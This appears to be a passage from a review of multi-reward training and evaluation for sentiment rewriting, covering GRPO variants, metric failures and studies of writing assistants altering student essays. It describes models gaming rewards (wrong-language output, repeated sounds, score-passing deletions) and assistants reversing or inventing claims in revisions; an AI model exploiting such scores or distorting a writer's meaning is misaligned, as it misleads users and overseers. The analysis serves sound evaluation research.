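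Scaling the rewards once, using averages and deviations from older translation data, also prevented the gaming. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a sensible scale matters more than rescaling every group. A developer of a rewriting system could get much of the benefit by measuring how much each score varies before training and scaling the scores to match, although the variation may differ between kinds of text.

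When rewards conflict strongly, balancing them can leave a model almost unchanged. In another experiment, one reward tended to favour long answers and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's first reward from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the second from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both nearly unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best behaviour in such a case. For the diner, though, such a model might just return the original complaint.

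### Repairing the readability score instead

Ichihara and colleagues also compared balancing with repair on English-to-Chinese translation, using a different readability score. Before training, 14.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese. Plain GRPO raised this to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO reduced it to 5.6%. They then added a large penalty to the readability score for any output that a language detector did not recognise as Chinese.

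| Training | Win rate without the penalty | Win rate with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 71.7% | 74.0% |

Repairing the score helped GRPO about as much as balancing did, and combining the two added only a few points.

Balancing worked here because the accuracy score already fell when the model wrote in the wrong language. That signal was too weak to affect the total until separate scaling strengthened it. Balancing didn't require anyone to know in advance how the model would exploit the scores, whereas the penalty required someone to notice the problem and have a tool that could detect it. But balancing can only help if the failure lowers at least one score. The sarcasm in B lowers neither of the soup scores, so only a repair could stop a model from producing it.

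### Changing the size of each update

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO's sum of rewards but changes the divisor, which in GRPO is the standard deviation of that sum. The variance of the sum is the total of all the rewards' variances and covariances, so a reward with a wide spread dominates it. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation and divides by the square root of their sum.

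In the invented group, the correlations sum to 1 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so CorrGRPO divides by 1 where GRPO divides by 0.36. Every advantage is therefore 0.36 times as large as under GRPO, but the advantages still have correlations of 0.97 with sentiment and −0.28 with meaning. CorrGRPO changes how strongly each group of outputs affects training, and how large the reward is relative to the penalty for moving away from the original model, but not which outputs in the group training favours.

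On a set of programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% after CorrGRPO, compared with 15.8% after GRPO. Hu and colleagues also report improvements in using software tools and resisting malicious instructions. The method assumes that the rewards and their weights are already right, and they state that it "does not correct biased or misspecified rewards". It would therefore not restore the balance between scores in a rewriting system whose meaning score already favours the wrong rewrites.

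### Giving more weight to the goal with more room to improve

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, scale each reward separately and then reduce the weight of any reward that is close to its maximum. If s is a reward's average as a fraction of its possible range, they multiply its weight by

(1 − s)^γ,

where a larger γ makes the reduction stronger. The idea is that training should concentrate on goals a model has not yet reached.

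Their results on mathematics show why equal influence may not be enough. They trained a model with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. Before training, it answered 47.8% of questions correctly on average across four benchmarks, using 2,212 tokens per answer. GRPO reduced its accuracy to 33.2%, and GDPO, another method that scales rewards separately, reduced it to 42.6%. With the new weighting, accuracy was 49.9% and answers averaged 856 tokens. The length reward was easy to satisfy, and without the new weighting it continued to influence training after there was little left to gain from it.

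In rewriting, the same rule could weaken the wrong score. A model that starts by making near-copies has a high meaning score and a low sentiment score. Suppose these average 0.9 and 0.3, and γ is 0.75, as in the mathematics experiment. The rule then multiplies the weight of meaning by 0.18 and that of sentiment by 0.77. If the two scores have a correlation of −0.5, the advantage has a correlation of about 0.98 with sentiment and −0.30 with meaning. Separate scaling had brought both correlations to 0.5, so the new weights undo that improvement.

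The meaning score would regain weight as its average fell, but only after the rewrites had lost some content. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no constraint to preserve goals a model has already achieved. The method gives the most weight to the score with the most room to improve, which seems more reasonable for a model learning mathematics than for one that starts with a faithful copy of the text.

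### Setting a minimum for meaning

A developer can also set a minimum for meaning and let training maximise sentiment subject to it. Hu and colleagues mention an earlier method of this kind, Safe RLHF (2023), which maximises a model's helpfulness subject to constraints on safety. For rewriting, the reward would be

R = S + μM,

with training raising μ when the average meaning score falls below the minimum and lowering it when there is room to spare. In the invented group, μ would have to exceed 2 before training stopped pushing meaning down. The developer doesn't need to know this number, only how much loss of meaning is acceptable.

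A constraint on the average meaning score can still allow some terrible rewrites. Suppose the average must be at least 0.6. The mixture of the five soup rewrites that has the highest sentiment score while meeting this minimum returns C two-thirds of the time and D one-third of the time. Its average meaning score is exactly 0.6, but every rewrite it returns either describes the meal falsely or doesn't mention it.

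A gate applies the minimum to each output separately. The role-play speech model in *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* had such a gate, which set the reward to zero when the error rate e in a transcript of the speech was above 20%. Otherwise the reward was

R = style + 15 − 10e.

The style score was usually around −4.7, so an output that passed the gate received about 8 to 10 points. Accuracy also counted heavily among the outputs that passed, since each percentage point of errors subtracted 0.1 points. That is slightly more than the average style gain from reward training when the model received audio of the earlier dialogue.

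The researchers then removed parts of the reward. The error rates are for outputs generated with access to the earlier dialogue, and listeners rated how well the speech suited the character and scene.

| Training | Error rate | Style score | Listeners' rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 3.3% | −4.725 | 3.18 |
| Full reward | 1.1% | −4.636 | 3.58 |
| Style only | 61.1% | −4.590 | 1.15 |
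| Accuracy only | 0.8% | −4.752 | 2.33 |

Rewarding style alone gave the best style score but the worst rating, because the model learned to end its speech with repeated sounds. Rewarding accuracy alone also made the speech worse. The full reward avoided both problems, but the experiment removed the gate and the deduction for errors together, so it does not show how much the gate contributed.

Gates and constraints balance scores without repairing them. The soup sentence has no script to check against, so a gate on its meaning score would work less well than the speech gate. A threshold of 0.6 removes only D. A threshold above 0.80 removes C, but it also removes E and leaves the unchanged complaint and the sarcastic one. A gate that checked for contradictions could remove C and keep E, but that would be a repair, because it would add information the meaning score lacks.

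A strict gate can also stop GRPO from learning. If every output for a prompt fails, all the rewards are zero, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. A model that rarely passes the gate would need some other training first.

### Keeping several scores apart

A sum or product also doesn't show which score is low. A rewrite with 0.9 for style and 0.3 for meaning gets the same result either way as one with 0.3 for style and 0.9 for meaning. In *STEER*, Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues (2023) tested whether keeping the scores separate would help. They trained a version of GPT-2 to rewrite text in 11 styles, such as Shakespeare and song lyrics, with scores for style, fluency and meaning.

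Their training method sorts a model's outputs into five levels by reward and labels each one with its level. The model learns to write outputs that match a given label, and a user can then request the highest level. One version gave each output a single label based on the product of the three scores, while the other gave it a separate label for each score.

| Reward | Style | Fluency | Meaning | Average product |
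|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label for the product | 42.8 | 79.0 | 62.6 | 19.9 |
| Three separate labels | 47.0 | 83.6 | 71.5 | 27.4 |

All three scores improved with separate labels, so style could improve without the lower meaning score seen under the single label. That lower score came at least partly from how the reward combined the scores.

Hallinan and colleagues checked for gaming by rescoring the final system with models that were not used in its training. Its average product fell from 34.3 to 29.4, still more than twice that of the next best system. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the new style classifier had the same design and training data as the old one and differed only in its random starting point, so the two may share many errors.

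Human raters were less favourable, giving the rewrites 65.4 out of 100 for preserving meaning, compared with 86.3 for GPT-3. The system's overall lead came from style, which only a classifier had measured. People could not easily check the classifier's scores, as three language researchers identified the style of sample texts correctly only 40% of the time. Sentiment was not among the 11 styles, and separate labels would not have corrected a classifier that mistook sarcasm for praise.

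### A meaning score that ignores deletions

*Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* applied several rewards to sentiment itself. The task was to rewrite a Yelp review so that it matched a requested rating from one to five stars. A model with 783 million parameters first learned from rewrites by GPT-4o-mini, after a classifier had removed those that missed the requested rating. PPO training then used the reward

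R = 0.5 · S + 0.3 · L + 0.2 · M.

S is the probability a classifier assigns to the requested rating. L measures whether the words in the rewrite are typical of reviews with that rating, such as "amazing" for five stars. M, the consistency reward, measures how closely the rewrite matches the source. The researchers chose the weights by ranking the rewards by importance, with consistency last, and did not search for better values.

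L may have more influence than the weights suggest. Its formula compares the rewrite's vocabulary with that of reviews at each star rating and magnifies the differences. If the vocabulary is 0.05 closer to five-star reviews than to four-star reviews, on a similarity scale that goes up to 1, the formula scores five stars e⁵ (about 148) times as high as four stars. Changing a few words could therefore move L from almost 0 to almost 1.

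A different problem with the consistency reward is that it does not penalise deletions. It finds the most similar source word for each word in the rewrite and averages the similarities, so words that appear only in the source do not enter the average. For example, the review "The food was great but the waiter was rude" could be rewritten as "The food was great". This rewrite sounds positive and does not contradict the source, and it would get a nearly perfect consistency reward even though it omits the complaint.

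The study's measure of content preservation has the same gap. It takes the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both texts and divides its length by the length of the rewrite. The shortened review gets 4/4, or 100%. Dividing by the length of the source instead would give 4/9, or 44%.

This makes the results hard to interpret. Compared with imitation alone, adding the classifier and consistency rewards raised the overlap with the source from 45.2% to 48.2%. The average distance from the requested rating hardly changed, from 0.223 to 0.219 stars. The model may have become more faithful or deleted more. Replacing the classifier with L gave almost the same results, with an overlap of 48.0% and a distance of 0.220 stars.

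Every version trained with rewards included the consistency reward, so the comparison cannot show how much that reward protected meaning. The study's main measure of success was the average of S and L, which the full reward raised from 0.43 to 0.45. Training had optimised S and L directly, and the average does not include a meaning score.

Giving the consistency reward more weight would not fix the gap and could encourage more deletion. A rewrite that keeps the waiter, such as "The food was great but the waiter could have been kinder", adds words with no close match in the source, so it would probably get a lower consistency reward than the shortened version. The score itself needs to change, for example by also finding the closest match in the rewrite for each source word, so that omitting the waiter lowers the reward.

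## Measurement studies: what sentiment and similarity scores miss

Before training on a score, a developer can look for what it misses by comparing it with people's ratings of the same rewrites. *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2023) found that researchers had done this for only a few of the field's automatic measures. The studies that have made this comparison since 2019 show where each kind of score goes wrong.

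### Why similarity to the source rewards copying

Similarity scores penalise a requested change just as they penalise an error, because they have no information about the request.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Sentiment Style Transfer*, illustrate the result with the complaint "The store is dump looking and management needs to change." The table gives their scores for five attempts to make it positive. The masked distance ignores sentiment words, and lower is better.

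| Output | BLEU with the source | Masked distance | Neutral nouns and verbs kept | Human rating for content (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The store is good looking and management does not need to change." | 0 | 0.41 | 100% | 5 |
| "The store looks nice and I really like the management." | 0 | 0.77 | 60% | 3.3 |
| "Friendly staff, reasonably organized and knowledge employees." | 0 | 1.03 | 0% | 0 |
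| "The store is dump." | 0.21 | 0.75 | 20% | 1.3 |
| "The store dump dump." | 0 | 0.76 | 20% | 1.3 |

BLEU scores a single sentence zero if it shares no four-word sequence with the comparison text. The best rewrite and an unrelated one therefore both score zero, and the only output with a positive score is a fragment that leaves the complaint unchanged.

Copying still has an advantage when the output is compared with a human rewrite instead of the source, because people often change only a few words. When Krishna and colleagues measured similarity to human rewrites on formality data, returning the source unchanged scored 80.1 out of 100. Two published systems scored 49.1 and 47.7, and Krishna and colleagues' own system, which was much better, scored 72.5. Including an unchanged copy as a baseline takes almost no effort and exposes the problem, since a system that scores below it on meaning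 may still be better.

### When the sentiment classifier disagrees with readers

In *A Hierarchical Reinforced Sequence Operation Method for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2019) built a system that edits a sentence one word at a time. They compared it with earlier systems on Amazon reviews, counting a rewrite as successful if raters gave it at least 4 out of 5 for fluency, content and sentiment.

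| System | Accepted by the classifier | BLEU against human rewrites | Successful according to raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation-based system | 72.4% | 34.0 | 35.5% |
| Template system by Li and colleagues | 64.3% | 34.8 | 9.0% |
| System by Xu and colleagues | 56.3% | 15.9 | 4.5% |
| Main system by Li and colleagues | 51.0% | 30.1 | 21.0% |
| Word-by-word editor | 40.2% | 41.9 | 47.0% |

The classifier gave its lowest score to the system that raters liked best. It also accepted only 43.2% of the human rewrites, so Wu and colleagues do not treat its results as a valid basis for comparison. BLEU ranked the best system first but the template system second, although fewer than one in ten of the template system's rewrites succeeded.

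Scoring sentiment on a finer scale helps only slightly. Mir and colleagues replaced the usual pass-or-fail score with a measure of how far the classifier's probabilities moved in the requested direction. With the better of two classifiers, this raised the correlation with human ratings of the change in sentiment from 0.537 to 0.558.

Some current work still uses one sentiment scorer for both training and evaluation. In *SENSESHIFT*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) train a model to replace a sentence in a story or review with a new one of a chosen sentiment. VADER, a rule-based program, both labels the training sentences and grades the output, so the grades cannot be used to find VADER's mistakes. The researchers reject BLEU because the new sentence is supposed to differ from the old one. They instead measure whether the new sentence fits its surroundings better or worse than the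 original, but they do not compare the content of the two sentences. In a blind test on 100 documents, eight annotators preferred the system's control of sentiment to its closest competitor's, which is better evidence than the VADER scores.

### Hiding the sentiment words

If similarity scores penalise changes to sentiment words, one remedy is to mask those words before computing the score. Mir and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Yelp reviews and listed the words that most influenced its predictions, such as "horrible" and "refreshing". They replaced every listed word in both the source and the rewrite with the same placeholder.

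Masking the sentiment words made the task easier for people, because they no longer had to decide for themselves which words counted as sentiment. Three raters scored how similar each pair of sentences was, and their agreement rose from 0.173 without masking to 0.297 with it. These figures are Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement of 0.297 is still low, and any automatic score validated against these ratings inherits their noise.

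The best automatic measure in the study was Word Mover's Distance, which is the total distance the words of one sentence would have to move in embedding space to become the words of the other. On masked text, its correlation with the human ratings was 0.483, against 0.429 for BLEU. But the study compares masking only with deleting the sentiment words and gives no correlations for unaltered text, so it doesn't show that masking improves an automatic score.

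Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, correlated many measures with human ratings of content in English, Hindi and Bengali. They describe masking as a slight improvement, but in their figures for sentiment transfer, it lowered the correlations of both cosine similarity and BLEU in all three languages. For cosine similarity, the correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.36 in English, from 0.33 to 0.19 in Hindi and from 0.43 to 0.28 in Bengali. This may be because the raters read the full sentences and noticed when a positive word did not suit the thing it described.

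Masking cannot detect that kind of error. If the list contains "slow", "lazy" and "great", masking makes the source "really slow and lazy service" identical to the rewrite "really great and great service", which Luo and colleagues gave as an example of a bad output. It also makes the diner's complaint identical to C, the false rewrite, if the list contains all four of their evaluative words.

Yu and colleagues instead propose counting the words that a rewrite should keep. Their measure, attribute hit, is the share of the source's sentiment-free nouns and verbs, along with some pronouns, that appear in the rewrite. In the table of store reviews, it separates the good rewrites from the bad ones, whereas the masked distance gives the second output a score no better than that of "The store dump dump."

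They suggest counting only nouns when a developer wants to allow freer rewrites. The nouns in the soup sentence are "soup" and "waiter". D scores 0% and the other four rewrites score 100%, so E now ties with C instead of scoring below it. "The waiter was cold and the soup was rude" would also score 100%.

The evidence for attribute hit is also limited. On Yelp, it ranked three systems on content in the same order as human raters did, but so did BLEU and the masked distance.

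### Comparing a range of settings instead of one

Even with good measures, a single pair of scores is a poor basis for judging a system, because most systems can raise one score by lowering the other. Mir and colleagues ran three systems, including those of Shen and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, at 12 settings in total and plotted the change in sentiment against how well content was preserved. In all three, content preservation and naturalness fell as the change in sentiment grew. The curves showed that two of the systems performed about equally well, although they looked very different at the ends of their ranges.

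The editor built by Wu and colleagues has an explicit control for the trade-off between changing sentiment and preserving content. It stops editing when a classifier's probability for the original sentiment falls below a threshold. A higher threshold makes it stop sooner, which preserves more content but leaves more of the old sentiment.

Random variation between training runs also moves a system along such a curve. Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transfer for Texts*, trained each of several systems five times from scratch. Between runs of the same system, sentiment accuracy varied by up to 5 percentage points and BLEU with the source by up to 8 points. The ranges of competing systems overlapped, so some published improvements may have been no larger than the difference between two runs of the same system.

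Yu and colleagues object for a similar reason to comparing single checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at one moment in training. If one model has better sentiment accuracy and the other is more fluent, readers cannot tell from two checkpoints whether one model is better throughout or the two are at different points on similar trade-off curves. They instead divide the checkpoints into bands of similar perplexity, record the best sentiment and content scores in each band, and average over three training runs. Of the three systems they tested, raters found the one that preserved content best to be the least natural.

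### How averaging hides failures

Krishna and colleagues surveyed 23 papers and found that only five combined the scores for style, meaning and fluency into one number. Some of these five averaged each score over the whole test set before combining them, so a system can do well by satisfying different goals on different sentences.

To demonstrate this, they built a system that rewrites nothing. It returns some of the sentences unchanged, which earns a high meaning score, and answers the rest with a random sentence in the target style, which earns a high style score. They chose the proportion of copies on separate data, settling on 40% for formality and 50% for Shakespeare. They then compared it with two published systems in two ways. One was the geometric mean of the three averages. The other multiplied the three scores for each sentence before averaging,

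J = average over all sentences of (style × meaning × fluency),

where style and fluency are either 0 or 1 for each sentence.

| System | Formality: averages combined | Formality: J | Shakespeare: averages combined | Shakespeare: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 7.3 | 51.6 | 4.1 |
| Published system, 2019 | 58.7 | 20.0 | 50.8 | 14.6 |
| Published system, 2020 | 58.5 | 18.6 | 53.5 | 16.3 |

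The trivial system narrowly beat both published systems on formality and one of them on Shakespeare. Scoring each sentence separately removed its advantage.

The study did not use sentiment data, but the same arithmetic applies. With the invented soup scores, a system that returns the unchanged complaint (A) half the time and "I love this place!" (D) the other half averages 0.505 for sentiment and 0.60 for meaning. The geometric mean of these averages is 0.55, close to the 0.58 of a system that always returns E. Multiplying each output's two scores before averaging gives 0.11 for the mixture and 0.34 for E.

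Tikhonov and colleagues devised a cruder trick for sentiment. They replaced each output that a classifier rejected with a copy of an accepted output for another sentence, choosing the one that overlapped most with the source. Accuracy rose to 100%, while BLEU with the source stayed within the normal variation between runs. BLEU with the human rewrites even increased, although the replacements were rewrites of other reviews. They still recommend adding BLEU with human rewrites to the usual scores, and ask for several human versions of each sentence.

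Scoring each sentence separately cannot help with an output such as B, the sarcastic complaint, which does well on every score.

### A test set in which the closer rewrite is the wrong one

Despite these faults, similarity scores often agree fairly well with people's judgments. Pauli and colleagues asked whether this agreement comes from the scores or from the rewrites that researchers happened to test.

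They started with the correlations between people's ratings of style and of content, which were negative only for the sentiment data of Mir and colleagues (−0.342). They suggest that good rewrites tend to succeed at everything, which raises the correlation, while large changes of style tend to damage content, which lowers it.

The design of the sentiment data probably adds to the second effect. Its ratings come from 12 settings that Mir and colleagues chose to trace a trade-off. Varying the settings this way would produce a negative correlation even if better rewrites were possible, so the correlation is weaker evidence of a real trade-off than it first appears.

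Similarity scores look better when the rewrites that change the most also lose the most content, because a score that penalises every change will then agree with the raters.

Pauli and colleagues therefore built a test set of 500 rewrites that breaks this link. They made two rewrites of each source sentence. One changes the style a lot and keeps the content, and the other stays close to the original wording but contains a deliberate error, such as a swapped, missing or invented detail. One source is the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President." In the faithful positive version, the two presidents strengthen "important ties over lunch", while in the faulty one the Chinese president enjoys lunch "with the Brazilian first lady".

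The researchers wrote 100 of the rewrites by hand, half of them for sentiment, and produced the other 400 with GPT-4o-mini. Three people rated each one. Their agreement on content was 0.768 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It was lower for sentiment, at 0.676, possibly because tone and content are harder to separate there. Even the faithful headline adds a claim about important ties that is not in the original.

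They tested eight measures, including BLEU and cosine similarity. METEOR, like BLEU, counts matching words. BERTScore matches words by their embeddings in context, and BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings. QuestEval generates questions about the texts and checks whether the same answers can be found in both. The last two measures were a 1 to 5 rating of each rewrite by Llama 3, a language model, and a new measure they developed based on likelihood. The table shows each measure's correlation with human ratings of content.

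| Measure | Existing system outputs, average | Existing sentiment data | New test set | New test set, sentiment only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | 0.50 | −0.17 | −0.82 |
| METEOR | 0.56 | 0.49 | −0.07 | −0.55 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.01 | −0.50 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.11 | −0.38 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Likelihood measure (8 billion parameters) | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
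| Llama 3 as judge | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

On the existing sentiment data, counting shared words seemed to work better than asking a language model. On the new sentiment items, BLEU nearly always ranked the wrong rewrite higher, while the language model usually ranked the right one higher.

Because the researchers designed the test set to make similarity scores misleading, the negative correlations don't show how often this happens in ordinary outputs. But the unfavourable cases matter most for a training reward. Training a model on sentiment and similarity together rewards small edits that produce the target sentiment score, even when those edits are false.

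### Scoring content by likelihood

The new measure uses a language model's probabilities to decide whether each word of a rewrite has a legitimate explanation. The model, a version of Llama 3, receives the source sentence with one of three instructions, which are to rewrite it in the requested style, to paraphrase it or to repeat it. For each token of the rewrite, the method records the probability of that token under each instruction, given the tokens before it. It then keeps the highest of the three and averages the logarithms:

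C = (1/n) Σ log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat),

where n is the number of tokens. A token lowers the score only if it is unlikely under all three instructions. In the faulty headline, "first lady" should be such a case.

A companion formula measures the change of style by averaging

p_style − max(p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

over the tokens. A word such as "wonderful" would count towards the style if it is much more likely when the instruction asks for a positive rewrite. On the existing sentiment data, this had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings of style, against 0.46 for the Llama judge.

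The content measure did much better than similarity on the new test set as a whole, but it showed no significant correlation on the sentiment items. This may be partly because it averages log-probabilities across tokens. A rewrite with nine tokens at a probability of 0.9 and one wrong detail at 0.01 scores −0.56, which is higher than the −0.69 for a faithful but freer rewrite whose ten tokens all have a probability of 0.5.

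The measure also handles omissions poorly, because a missing detail has no token to score. C would probably pass, since "kind" is a likely word when the instruction is to make a complaint about a waiter more positive.

### Negation and antonyms

Many of the most damaging errors in a rewrite involve a single word. Adding "not" reverses a claim, as does swapping "cold" for "hot".

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested whether modern embedding models detect negation. In one example, the source sentence was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", and people had rated a paraphrase of it 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. One model gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 and the negated source 0.94. Of the nine models Cao shows for this example, eight gave the negation a higher score than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave them equal scores.

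Cao then repeated the comparison across a standard dataset of sentence pairs, using a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. The negated sentence was closer to the original than a sentence on a different topic in 99.27% of cases, which is reasonable. But it was closer than a roughly equivalent sentence in 51.57% of cases. Even when people considered the second sentence almost identical in meaning, its embedding was closer to the original's than the negation's was in only 77.25% of cases.

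The problem is worse in longer texts, because one word is a smaller part of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a long example about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gave a higher score, 0.98.

The embedding may still contain information about negation that the similarity score misses. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied models that match captions to images, and found that adding "not" to a phrase shifted the phrase's embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction. Comparing whole vectors makes poor use of that shift. In a similar test of a model that matches text to sounds, *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that negating a concept changed the text embedding only 12% as much as replacing it with another concept.

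To make embeddings more sensitive to negation, Cao measures how much each dimension helps to separate paraphrases from negations, then gives the helpful dimensions exponentially more weight. The new weights improved the detection of negation, and the models did not need retraining. Cao recommends them only for tasks where negation matters, because other tasks depend more on the topic.

Recent evidence on antonyms is thinner. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes text encoders as insensitive to both negation and antonyms, and trains them further on contrasting examples written by a language model. A score that was sensitive to antonyms would penalise C more heavily, which is appropriate when a rewrite should preserve the diner's complaint but not when the instruction is to flip the sentiment.

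### Language models as judges of rewrites

A language model can take the instruction into account, which no similarity score does. In the 2025 study by Mukherjee and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings of sentiment change in English correlated at 0.92 with human ratings, compared with 0.51 for a trained classifier. The improvement held in Hindi (0.87) and Bengali (0.82).

GPT-4 did much less well at judging content. Its scores had a correlation of 0.42 with human ratings in English, compared with 0.54 for cosine similarity. By rank correlation, however, GPT-4 was ahead, with 0.36 to 0.27. A few rewrites that were obviously unrelated to their source may explain cosine similarity's lead in the first comparison.

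The choice of model matters a great deal. In the same study, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had correlations of only 0.16 for sentiment and 0.24 for content. Asking it a yes-or-no question about sentiment, instead of requesting a rating, raised the sentiment correlation to 0.49. Pauli and colleagues tested a Llama judge that did much better, but they identify it as the 70-billion-parameter version in their main text and as the smaller version in their appendix.

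Prompt wording also matters, mostly where judging is hard. Across the four prompts that Pauli and colleagues tried, correlations stayed between 0.80 and 0.83 on their own test set but ranged from 0.17 to 0.36 on the existing sentiment data. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) also found that better prompting helped judges inconsistently. People in that study agreed less about style than about content, which limits how well any judge of style can do.

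All these correlations come from rewrites that no one had optimised against the judge, so they are better evidence that a strong judge is useful for evaluation than that it would be safe to use as a reward.

### What each measure would leave open to exploitation

A reward needs to be accurate on the outputs that training can find, so it helps developers to know which bad rewrites score well. The table applies the measurement studies to the part of the reward that scores meaning preservation.

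| Meaning score | Bad rewrites that can still score well |
|---|---|
| BLEU with the source | The unchanged complaint, or the complaint with "great" in front |
| Embedding similarity | A reversed claim, or one wrong detail in a long text |
| Similarity with sentiment words masked | Any praise in place of any criticism |
| Share of neutral nouns and verbs kept | The right words in a false or meaningless sentence |
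| Likelihood measure | An omission, or one wrong detail among predictable words |
| Language model as judge | Whatever the prompt permits or the judge overlooks |

Adding a sentiment classifier rules out leaving the complaint unchanged, but little else. Liu, Neubig and Wieting found that when the classifier is paired with BLEU, the easiest exploit is to put a strong word at the front. Embedding similarity allows C, and masking makes C ideal. A classifier that treats "game" as negative would still accept a rewrite that changes the product, although a count of neutral nouns would penalise it.

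A strong language model is the only measure here that might reject both B and C while accepting E, but its prompt has to describe the right task. Pauli and colleagues asked their judge to check the content "which does not relate to the style". If the style is "more positive", a judge could reasonably treat the soup's temperature as part of the style and give C full marks. For the diner, the prompt would have to require that the rewrite still report the cold soup and the rude waiter, however gently.

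## Observations of writing assistants in use: shifts in tone and meaning

In the laboratory experiments, researchers knew the reward and could see which score a bad rewrite did well on. Companies rarely publish the rewards they use to train their chatbots, and people usually ask for an edit or an improvement, not for a higher sentiment score. Researchers who study these assistants have therefore compared texts before and after an edit. They find that assistants change more than people do and often shift texts in the same direction, but the researchers disagree on whether that direction is towards a more cheerful tone.

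### What assistants did to 86 student essays

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student wrote a first draft, received comments from an expert and then wrote a second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the results with the students' second drafts. Each prompt asked for a general revision, minimal edits, better grammar, a completion or an expansion.

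The researchers counted emotional words using a standard list that links English words to sentiments and emotions. In general revisions, the models increased the density of positive words by 37% to 54% and of negative words by 24% to 38%, making the essays more emotional overall. The students' own revisions typically changed each category by less than 5%. The ranges don't show which figures belong to the same model, so the ratio of positive to negative words could have stayed about the same or risen by up to a quarter.

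Some of this increase may be a side effect of a more formal style. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and articles and similar words by 25% to 50%, so content words, pleasant or unpleasant, made up a larger share of the text. Scoring by word list also misses context, so the "good" in "not good" would count as positive.

Abdulhai and colleagues looked for changes in meaning by measuring how far revision moved each draft's embedding. The students' revisions moved the embeddings short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essays. But embeddings reflect topic and style as well as claims, so this movement alone does not show that the argument changed.

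The published examples are better evidence. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Asked to revise for grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. It still concluded that America is not ready, but it dropped "perhaps". It also added that the country should wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently, which turned the student's doubt about whether they are worthwhile into a question of timing.

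Another essay opens with a crash on a slippery road that injured friends of the student's roommate. GPT-5 mini's general revision attributes the crash partly to "impaired driving judgment" and a lapse of attention, causes the student never gave. It also describes the student as supporting continued development of the technology. The student had only listed some benefits before expressing wariness, and in their own second draft they argued against popularising the cars.

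Other revisions kept the writer's position. In an essay about the dangers and cost of self-driving cars, GPT-5 mini's general revision kept the conclusion that the risks outweigh the advantages. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, but they base this on a qualitative reading of the essays.

### What the instructions allowed

Despite its name, the "minimal" instruction, "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", limited the length but not the number of changes. On a measure of how much word frequencies differ between two drafts, where 0 means no difference, the minimal revisions averaged 0.57 to 0.62. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48, and most of the students' revisions fell between 0.2 and 0.3.

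The grammar instruction was narrower, but the models also received the experts' comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. Without the comments, grammar revisions moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 in one embedding space. The shift roughly tripled when the comments were included, to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. A plain request to fix the grammar therefore seems to change the average essay fairly little. Emotional wording, however, increased even more without the comments.

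*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that models editing scientific abstracts made wider changes than people did. Specifying the scope of the edit reduced the difference but did not remove it.

### Neutral essays and generous reviews

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 45 had no assistant and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the second group used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the people without an assistant. Among the heavy users, the share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher than in the group without an assistant. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than that group did, but were about as satisfied with them.

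The assistant may not have caused all of the extra neutrality. The researchers assigned access to it at random, but participants chose how much to use it, and people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. In one published transcript, a participant asked for an opening from "an objective point of view" and then a more subjective passage, so the balance was partly the participant's idea. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the essays as for, against or neutral, and it may have misclassified some.

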